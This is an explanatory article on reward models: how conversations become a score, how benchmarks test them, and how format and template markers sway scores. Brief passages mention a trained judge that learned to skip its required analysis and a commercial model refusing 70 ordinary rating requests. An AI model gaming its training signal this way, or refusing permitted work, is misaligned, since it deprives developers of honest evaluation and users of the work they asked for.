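# Reward models: how they turn a conversation into a score, and how format changes that score

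## What is a reward model, and what is it used for?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, called the score or reward. If people would prefer one response to another, it should get the higher score. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) train reward models because they need to judge far more responses than people could read.

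The idea predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, so it needs a rule that turns behaviour into reward. For tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write that rule. A person could watch and give the reward, but these programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for people to supervise. Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of behaviour, fitted a neural network to the judgements, and used the network to reward the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgements, which took under an hour to collect.

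### Why people compare instead of grading

The people in that experiment compared clips in pairs instead of scoring them. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people could say which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. An answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This makes sense, because someone giving scores has to apply the same scale from the first item to the last, while someone comparing has to consider only the two clips on the screen. In a separate test with computer-generated judgements, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores for the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

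For text, another reason is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A labeller can therefore usefully judge responses that she could not have written.

A preference pair records one such judgement. It consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The pair below paraphrases an example in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course that accompanies the book.

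| | |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. |
| Chosen | Air molecules scatter blue light, which has a short wavelength, more strongly than they scatter red light. |
| Rejected | Light does something in the atmosphere and it's basically just physics. |

Neither response is false, but the second loses because it is vague. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred this response to the other one. Both may be wrong, or both right, and the pair can still be useful for training. Many labelling interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training.

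The labels do not have to come from people. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, and many teams look for something cheaper. In *RewardBench 2*, a study of how to test reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their own on a public set of about 270,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had picked the better response. Automatic checks can also supply pairs, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Recent training sets mix these sources. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, combines HelpSteer3, in which professional annotators compared responses and wrote down their reasons, with pairs of programs in which one version contains a planted bug.

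To build a reward model, developers usually copy an existing language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the pairs until the chosen response tends to score higher than the rejected one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores. Once trained, the reward model can score a single response to a prompt without a second response for comparison, so it can stand in for the human judge as often as needed. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the things a single score has to cover, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them changed.

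### Four uses for the score

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, known as the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still describes this sequence (preference data, then a reward model, then a policy) as the basic template. An alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Malik and colleagues compared the two methods from the same starting model. That model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, the DPO version averaged 60.3, and their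 best PPO run scored higher.

Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n responses to the same prompt $x$, the reward model $r$ scores them all, and the user sees only the winner:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_j)$$

This requires generating n times as much text for each answer but no training, so researchers often use it as a quick check on a reward model.

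Filtering training data works in much the same way, except that developers fine-tune the model on the responses they select. They have the current model write many responses to each prompt, 10 to 30 or more by Lambert's account, and keep those with the highest scores. The developers of Llama 2 Chat did this. Reward models can also audit existing data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes using one to score both responses in every pair in several public preference datasets, to see how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one. Some of these uses are circular. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, includes a method that retrains a reward model on labels it assigned itself with high confidence, which seems unlikely to remove any bias in the original scores.

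Developers also use automatic judges to evaluate finished models by scoring two systems' answers to the same questions. The judge is usually a generative reward model, a language model that writes a verdict or grade instead of returning a number from a scoring layer. Popular chatbot tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval work this way.

### How researchers test a reward model

The standard test is simple. Take preference pairs that the reward model did not see in training, score both responses, and count how often the chosen one comes out ahead:

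$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) > r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Guessing which response in a pair is better gives 50% accuracy. If the labels record taste, people disagree about them, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. According to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, disagreement between annotators caps accuracy on the older test sets at 60 to 70%. To avoid this limit, their benchmark, RewardBench, uses pairs in which one response is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the code or an incorrect fact. It has 2,985 prompts covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and the final score also gives some weight to the older test sets. The best reward model at the time scored 89.0.

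In some of RewardBench's harder chat questions, the rejected response is fluent and well made but answers a slightly different prompt. Starling-RM-34B, which placed fifth overall with a score of 81.4, ranked only 31.3% of the pairs correctly in one subset of these questions. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the model must be responding to some property that the wrong answers have more of.

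RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built a year later, replaces pairs with sets of four responses, one chosen and three rejected. A reward model gets an item right only if it scores the chosen response highest, so guessing gives 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, in six domains: factuality, maths, safety, precise instruction following, staying on topic, and "ties". Ties are questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

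Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because one wrong comparison out of three fails the whole item. If a model wins 80% of single comparisons and its errors are independent, it will win all three only about 51% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026), another recent benchmark, reports accuracy on both single comparisons and whole items for this reason. On the counselling dialogues in *PRMB* (2026), Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 84% of pairs correctly but picked the best of several responses only 61% of the time. A ranking accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two tests produced it.

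In Malik and colleagues' mid-2025 results, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average on RewardBench 2, at 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5. Nearly every model did worst on precise instruction following, which has remained difficult. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a new judge that can use tools scored 55.0 on that part, while the best of the other judges scored 41.9.

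A reward model's ranking accuracy predicts its usefulness better for best-of-n sampling than for RLHF. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling with 16 responses per prompt, and the results correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' average RewardBench 2 scores. For RLHF, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the benchmark could identify the worst ones, but that all the decent ones led to about equally good policies. The most harmful factor was building the reward model from a different starting model than the policy, and some of the benchmark's highest scorers failed to improve the policy for that reason.

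### Format and content

Ranking accuracy has another limit, which matters more here. It measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response higher, but not why. If the chosen response in most pairs is the one with headings and bullet points, a reward model could rank many pairs correctly by counting bullet points. Some dataset builders guard against such shortcuts. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, for example, comments that would give away the planted bugs are removed from the programs, so that a model has to look at the code.

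To look into this one has to separate format from content. Format is how a text is presented: markup, lists, length, punctuation, and also the fixed markers that wrap each turn of a conversation before a model reads it. Content is what the text says. One of the maths prompts in RewardBench 2 gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. Here is a correct answer as a plain sentence:

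```
The triangle is acute and scalene, because all three angles are below 90° and no two are equal.
```

And here is the same answer as a list with bold text, in the raw form in which a reward model receives it:

```
The triangle is:
- **Acute**, because all three angles are below 90°.
- **Scalene**, because no two angles are equal.
```

The asterisks and hyphens appear as bold type and bullets on a user's screen. For the reward model, they are extra characters in the input, and nothing in its design keeps them from affecting the score. Both versions make the same two claims and give the same two reasons. The rejected answers in the benchmark differ in content because they call the triangle obtuse, which is wrong in any format.

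This raises two questions. Should the score change when only the format does? And does it?

Whether format should affect the score depends on the prompt. Another item in RewardBench 2 includes the instruction to end every sentence with an emoji. The chosen response does so and the three rejected ones don't, so a reward model that ignored emojis couldn't tell which response was right. When the user asks for a format, the format is part of the task. The triangle prompt doesn't ask for a format, and a list adds nothing to a two-part answer, so the two versions ought to score about the same. In a good deal of ordinary text, such as a recipe, a list helps the reader even if the user didn't ask for one. People have good reason to prefer the list in these cases, so a reward model that tracks human preference should score it somewhat higher. How much higher is hard to say, partly because labellers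 bring habits that nobody asked them to apply. Lambert counts preferences for certain formatting and for length among the biases that pass from preference data into the finished model.

The format gap is the reward model's score for the marked-up version of an answer minus its score for the plain version. In an invented example, a reward model gives the plain correct answer 2.0 and the bulleted correct answer 2.6, a format gap of 0.6. It gives 2.3 to a bulleted answer that wrongly says a triangle is obtuse. If a benchmark compares the two bulleted answers, the correct one wins, so the ranking accuracy looks fine. But if best-of-n chooses between the plain correct answer and the bulleted wrong one, the user gets the wrong answer.

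## How does a conversation become one number?

Software joins the messages of a conversation into one string, and the reward model computes its score from that string. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Italy, a chatbot answers "Rome", and the user then asks how many people live there. The chatbot replies "About 2.8 million". The reward model scores that last reply, and everything before it counts as the prompt.

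### Wrapping the messages in a template

The string has to show who wrote which part. A chat template does this by putting fixed markers around each message. Developers usually keep the template of the language model from which they built the reward model, and language models have no common standard. Three styles are widespread:

| Style | User's messages | Chatbot's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
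| Headers, as in Llama 3 | a header with the word "user" before, an end marker after | a header with the word "assistant" before, an end marker after |
| Plain labels, as in Anthropic's early preference data | the word "Human" and a colon before | the word "Assistant" and a colon before |
| Instruction tags, as in Mistral's early chat models | an opening tag before and a closing tag after, both in square brackets | no label before, an end marker after |

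So three reward models receive the conversation about Rome as three different texts. The Llama-style text contains at least four headers and four end markers. With plain labels, only the end of the text shows that the last answer is complete. With instruction tags, the answers "Rome" and "About 2.8 million" have no label, and only the tags around the questions show that the rest comes from the chatbot.

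Some reward models have their own template. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of using reward models to pick training data, covers six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of them receive the conversation in an ordinary chat template, but the DPA model, which is based on Mistral-7B, receives it inside a fixed string.

A reward model returns a number for any string, so a wrong template produces no error message. Anyone who runs the model has to find out which template its developers trained it with.

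### From text to tokens to a score

A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the Llama style, the end marker is a single token reserved for this purpose. In the plain style, "Human" and the colon are ordinary tokens that could also appear in a user's message.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, a token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. This restriction, called causal masking, comes from the language model, which was trained to predict the next token and could otherwise have seen the answer. In the example, the hidden state at "Rome" cannot depend on the question about population, which comes later. Only the last token's hidden state can depend on the entire conversation, so a reward model computes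 the score from it.

Call the last token's hidden state $h_T$. It has $d$ entries, a few thousand in the models discussed here. The last layer of the reward model is a row $W$ of $d$ weights, which the model learned in training. The score is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight:

$$r = W \cdot h_T = \sum_{i=1}^{d} W_i \, h_{T,i}$$

If $h_T$ and $W$ had three entries each instead of thousands, $h_T = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $W = (0.5, 1, 2)$ would give a score of $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. $W$ needs only one row because the reward model outputs one number. A language model has a similar last layer, but with one row for every token in its vocabulary, because it scores every candidate for the next token.

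This calculation has no random step. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored the same texts on another type of graphics card, at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher for all three models they checked. If two people get clearly different scores for the same conversation from the same model, they most likely gave it different input strings.

### Earlier turns and over-long input

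Earlier turns affect the score only because they are in the string. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this effect on 163 multi-turn conversations from HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings. They scored each final response twice, once after the full conversation and once after the last user message alone. In the example, the second version would include "How many people live there?" without identifying the place. Removing the earlier turns changed the score by an average of between 0.57 and 1.08 standard deviations for each of the seventeen models.

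Keeping all of the user's messages but removing the chatbot's earlier answers moved the scores of sixteen models by 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations. It moved the DPA model's scores by 1.40, twice as much as removing the whole history did. Perhaps its fixed string works badly with several user messages in a row, though nobody has tested this. These figures are average sizes of the shift, up or down, and don't measure how often two responses would swap places.

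In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read and compared chatbot answers, then checked whether language models and reward models gave weight to the same words. The three reward models resembled the human readers more closely when the input contained the prompt as well as the response. This is some evidence about which words influence the hidden states, but it doesn't show whether including the prompt improves the scores.

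Every reward model has a maximum input length, and software truncates conversations that exceed it. Cutting from the left removes the earliest turns, and perhaps the question, but keeps the response intact. Cutting from the right removes the end of the response and its end marker, so the score comes from whichever token is now last, perhaps in the middle of a sentence.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut off the end of any input longer than 4,096 tokens. The longest input in their main tests had 3,746 tokens, so none were cut. In another test set, only four inputs exceeded the limit, all for the DPA model. When they trained their own small reward models, they set the limit at 2,048 tokens, which affected 13 of 13,334 texts. Long documents would presumably exceed such limits much more often.

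### What happens without the end marker

An experiment near the end of *Poolwise* suggests that losing a single marker can do harm, even though the marker has nothing to do with the subject of the conversation. The experiment builds on a simple check of whether a reward model takes the prompt into account. The check scores a response under its own prompt, then under four random prompts from other conversations, and measures how far the score falls. With the normal template, between 88% and 99% of responses, depending on the model, scored higher under their own prompt than under all four others, compared with 20% for guessing.

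The average fall is the mismatch penalty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure it in standard deviations of the scores that responses get under their own prompts. They then repeated the check after removing the template's start marker, its end marker or both:

| Reward model | Normal template | No start marker | No end marker | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
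| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2.77 | 2.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 2.22 | 2.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.64 | 3.77 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.21 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 3.33 |

The start marker makes almost no difference. Without the end marker, four of the models nearly stop penalizing a response that belongs to a different question. URM normally lowers the score of such a response by more than three standard deviations, but without the end marker it lowers the score by about a quarter of one.

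The DPA model's penalty doesn't change at all because the model has no end marker to remove, so the result isn't evidence of robustness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count only five of their six main models as having an end marker, and DPA is the exception. A fair test of DPA would have to delete the closing part of its fixed string.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report the drop without proposing a cause. The most likely cause, though this is inference, is how reward models are trained. Training compares the outputs at the last tokens of two responses and ignores the outputs everywhere else. If every training example ends with the same marker, the model only has to produce a useful score at that marker. Without it, the last layer computes the score from the hidden state of a final word or full stop, where training never required a useful score. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 still has a penalty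 of 2.22 without the marker, so models must differ in how much of the score they compute before reaching it. It is less clear why ArmoRM and URM do a little better with both markers gone than with only the end marker gone.

If the same scale is used for both templates, part of the drop could come from scores bunching closer together in general, rather than from a weaker link to the prompt. The test also covers only wrong prompts, so it doesn't show how often changing the template would reverse the ranking of two responses to the same prompt. Still, a script that omits the end marker, or cuts it off with the end of a long answer, will return scores that look normal.

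### How a score develops along a response

The last layer can produce a number at any token, but developers normally use only the one at the last token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven ordinary reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and also tested the numbers from earlier tokens. The models ranked 84% to 94% of preference pairs correctly at the last token, but only 48% to 60% halfway through the responses, which is close to guessing.

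Half an answer contains less information than a whole one, of course, but Nikulkov showed that this isn't the main reason. He trained a second set of models on the same data with two additions to the usual objective. Write $r_k$ for the output at token $k$ of a response and $r_K$ for the output at its last token. The first addition penalises the distance between each output and the final score, and the second penalises jumps between neighbouring outputs:

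$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2$$

In both formulas, training moves the earlier output towards the later one and treats the later one as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by moving its final score towards its earlier outputs. The average minimises squared error, so the best output at any token is the average final score over all the ways the answer might continue. If half of the likely continuations end at a score of 3 and the other half at 1, the model should output 2 at that token.

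Nikulkov calls this temporally coherent reward modelling. It raised the halfway accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B model from 51% to 85% and that of the largest model from 60% to 89%, while their accuracy at the last token hardly changed. Some of the small models gained much less, and the one with 1.7 billion parameters gained only about five points. Because the outputs now form a meaningful curve, subtracting each one from the next shows how much a single token raised or lowered the score.

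The clearest illustration uses the question about the capital of Italy. Nikulkov had a coherent model with 32 billion parameters score five answers:

- "Rome" got the highest final score.
- "It is Rome" fell at first, then rose sharply once "Rome" appeared.
- "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" fell after the first word and recovered only partly, once the addition turned out to be true.
- "Rome, GA", which names a town in the US state of Georgia, lost score with the ending.
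- "Rome, also known as The City of Love" lost score too, since that nickname belongs to Paris.

The last two drops are desirable. The others are more interesting for a study of format, because "Rome" and "It is Rome" give the same information. For this model, the two extra words lowered the score, and the correct answer didn't make up the difference. A user may well prefer the shorter version, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake, but it comes from wording and not from content. Another model could just as easily give the full sentence a higher score.

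Content errors produce a different pattern. One prompt was for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. An answer that gave 10 instead of 8 lost score abruptly at the wrong number and regained some of it over the later, correct numbers. Another answer lost score for continuing to an eleventh number. The ordinary model's curves for the same answers were noise.

Even in the coherent models, the score often jumps at the end marker. Nikulkov explains that until the marker arrives, the answer could still continue and add a mistake or a missing fact. This suggests a second reason for the results in *Poolwise*, which is that an answer without its end marker may resemble an unfinished one. Both explanations could be true, and the existing data can't separate them.

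In a model with the special training, an output in the middle of an answer estimates how the whole answer will probably turn out, given how answers in the training data usually continue. It does not grade the words so far. Nikulkov's own checks showed that these outputs only approximate the average they are meant to represent, with errors that shrink towards the end of the response. An ordinary reward model's outputs can't be read this way, so it would be a mistake to interpret the ups and downs in a token-by-token plot of them.

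In RLHF, PPO normally trains an extra network (the value model) to predict the final score from a partial response. A coherent reward model already does that, so one frozen network can do both jobs. In Nikulkov's experiments, this cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the resulting policies got similar scores from a separate reward model.

### One output, several outputs, or a written verdict

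The reward models described so far have a single output, which is the most common design. Some models have a scoring layer with several outputs. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also lists two families besides models with a scoring layer: generative reward models, and models that derive a score from DPO training.

A model with several outputs has one row of weights for each attribute of a response, and so produces several numbers from the same hidden state. HelpSteer2, for instance, has human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and developers can train one output to match each rating. To get a single score, they combine the outputs $s_1, \dots, s_m$ with weights $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

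$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \, s_j$$

The weights can have a large effect on the score. Suppose a response is rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, and helpfulness has a weight of 1. If verbosity has a weight of 0.25, the score is 4. If its weight is −0.25, the score is 2. An advantage of this design is that anyone can see and change a preference for long answers, which would otherwise be hidden inside $W$. This is only true of attributes that someone thought to rate, and a preference for bullet points could still affect the helpfulness output.

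ArmoRM's helpfulness output and its combined score come from the same hidden state, but the helpfulness output alone has a mismatch penalty of 3.6 standard deviations, while the combined score has a penalty of 2.3. A benchmark result for ArmoRM therefore depends on which of the two the tester used.

Having several outputs doesn't make a model better or worse at ranking. Among the six main models in *Poolwise*, URM, which has attribute outputs, ranked 85% of RewardBench's harder chat pairs correctly, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, which has a single output, ranked 89% correctly. The two weakest were Tulu-3 with one output (56%) and ArmoRM with several (67%). The training data seem to matter more than the number of outputs. Models with several outputs still depend on the end marker, since all the outputs are computed from the same last token. ArmoRM and URM had the largest drops in the table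 above.

DPO training gives a score without any scoring layer. The score is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write a response than the model it started from:

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Every token contributes to this ratio, so the last one has no special role. In Nikulkov's comparison, such models ranked 78% to 84% of pairs correctly at the end of the response, clearly fewer than ordinary reward models of the same size. Halfway through the response, they still ranked 74% to 80% correctly, with no extra training for partial answers.

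Generative reward models keep the language model's original last layer. They often take two responses as input and write text that ends by naming the better one. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this in two passes. In the first, it picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. In the second, it checks those problems and names a winner. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for a wrong verdict and a far larger one for ignoring the two-pass format. Without the larger penalty, the model learned to skip the analysis and write only the verdict.

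Their version with 14 billion parameters averaged 84.2 over three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best single-output model, which had 70 billion. The single-output model scored higher on RewardBench, 95.1 to 92.1, but much lower on RM-Bench, 70.9 to 85.9. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices subtle errors and avoids being distracted by style. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training, averaged 77.7, so a written verdict does not guarantee accuracy.

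Reward models that write out a verdict are much slower than those that output only a score. On the same hardware, a single-output model with 7 billion parameters took 0.015 seconds per item, while the two-pass models of Jiao and colleagues took 9.5 to 15.9 seconds. A model that only compares pairs also needs at least 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 responses. Run one after another, these would take the faster two-pass model more than two minutes, while the single-output model could score all 16 responses in a quarter of a second.

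When a model reads two responses at once, their order is another formatting choice. Nikulkov used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare the answers of two finished chatbots and ran every comparison in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 22.8% of cases.

A generative model can also grade one response at a time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5. They scored each response by averaging the five digits, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it. The most probable digit was 5 for between 55% and 77% of responses, depending on the model, so using that digit as the score would have left many responses tied, with no way to rank them.

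Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, were asked for the rating ten times each, and the answers were averaged. A few requests produced no digit, including 70 that Sonnet refused. Even after averaging, 27% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt got equal grades from one model and 36% from the other. A scoring layer rarely produces a tie because its output can take almost any value.

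## What does the number mean?

Suppose a reward model trained on preference pairs gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another answer to the same prompt a score of 0.2. The difference of 1 means that about 73% of people should prefer the higher-scoring answer. The 1.2 on its own means almost nothing. Both facts follow from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### From comparisons to a training loss

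Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and its best-known use is ranking sports teams by wins and losses. Applying it to text takes some assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out. Every response to a prompt has a true value $r$. A labeller perceives that value plus a personal error $b$, and picks whichever response seems better to her. She therefore prefers response 1 when $r_1 + b_1 > r_2 + b_2$, which is the same as $b_2 - b_1 < r_1 - r_2$. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), the chance of this is

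$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. It turns a difference of 0 into 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 3 into 95%.

Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the reward model assigns the actual choice a probability of $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. Taking the negative logarithm gives a loss that developers can add up over all pairs:

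$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Here it is for a few pairs of scores:

| Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 6.2 | 5.2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

The second row adds 5 to both scores in the first row. This doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores.

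The slopes of the loss lead to the same conclusion:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c} = -(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)) \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_r} = 1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

When the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a strength of 0.27, so it does not directly push their average. The average can still drift, because all scores come from the same weights and an update for one prompt also changes the scores for others.

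The labels do determine how large the differences should be. If three out of four labellers prefer a response, the loss is lowest at a difference of $\log 3$, about 1.1. If every labeller always agrees, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite value minimizes it. Large differences are also hard to estimate. A difference of 5 predicts 99.3% agreement and a difference of 7 predicts 99.9%, and it takes thousands of labels to tell those apart. For the same reason, the error bound that Sun and colleagues derive for estimated differences gets looser as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1.

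### Ratings fix the level

Some developers train on ratings instead, by regression. If a person rated a response $h$ and the model gives it a score $r$, the loss is the squared error $(r - h)^2$. Suppose two responses have ratings of 3 and 2. Scores of 3 and 2 have no loss. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the Bradley–Terry loss, but here it gives each response a loss of 25.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on matched data, using the HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 0 to 4, and the same annotators' statements of which response was better and how strongly they preferred it. All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. On RewardBench, regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, while ordinary Bradley–Terry training scored 91.5, or 92.7 when pairs with a strong preference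 got more weight. So the two methods rank responses about equally well as long as training uses the strength of the preference.

Regression and Bradley–Terry models produce scores on very different scales. The regression scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. The best Bradley–Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. Wang and colleagues made this model by training the regression model on comparisons and extrapolating the change in its weights, and nothing in the loss kept its scores between 0 and 4. For filtering data, they recommend regression models when there is a fixed cut-off, and Bradley–Terry models only when comparing responses to the same prompt.

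Ratings are limited too, because they are coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Developers can also shift the scores after training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, adds a constant to the reward model's output so that answers written by the labellers score 0 on average. A positive score then means roughly "better than a typical human-written answer". But the constant is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

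### What more comparisons can't settle

Preference pairs almost always consist of two responses to one prompt, so the constant can be different for every prompt. Take any reward function $r$ and any function $c$ that depends only on the prompt $x$, and define

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the prompt offset. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so $r'$ and $r$ give the same score differences, loss and ranking accuracy. Preference data can't distinguish between the infinitely many choices of $c$, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that more data doesn't help. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and should not treat a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

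Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the problem more generally by asking which reward functions would still fit the data if it were infinite. The remaining ambiguity is harmless when all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended use, so a dataset can be good enough for one purpose but not another.

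Skalse and colleagues show that labellers who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about the scores than labellers who never do. If everyone always prefers A to B and B to C, any scores in that order fit. If 73% prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C, the gap between B and C must be about twice the gap between A and B. They stress that this depends on the errors following the assumed pattern exactly, which is unlikely with real labellers.

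Ratings can remove the ambiguity, and so can comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such a comparison depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets, so enough of them would leave only one unknown constant for the whole model. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model allows these comparisons. They also prove that, under some assumptions about how quality is distributed, the gaps in quality between responses are larger on average across prompts than within one, which should make the labels more reliable. But a labeller would have to decide whether a good soup recipe is better than a mediocre cover letter, and the proof assumes that this question has a right answer.

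The shortcut of counting bullet points is a more serious ambiguity than the offset because it changes the order of responses to the same prompt, which harms every use of the score. If the better answer in every pair also has more bullets, adding pairs from the same source won't expose the shortcut, however many are added, but a few pairs in which the plain answer is better would. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one in this kind of data.

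### When the offset matters

Best-of-n compares responses to one prompt, so adding a constant to all of their scores leaves the winner unchanged.

For RLHF, the argument takes one more step. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty, which is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that maximises this objective exactly is

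$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding the same offset $c(x)$ to every answer's score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the best policy's formula by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. Suppose the starting model writes two answers equally often, their scores are 1.2 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy writes them 73% and 27% of the time. Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 give the same result. Real training only approximates this optimum, and some researchers subtract an estimated offset during training.

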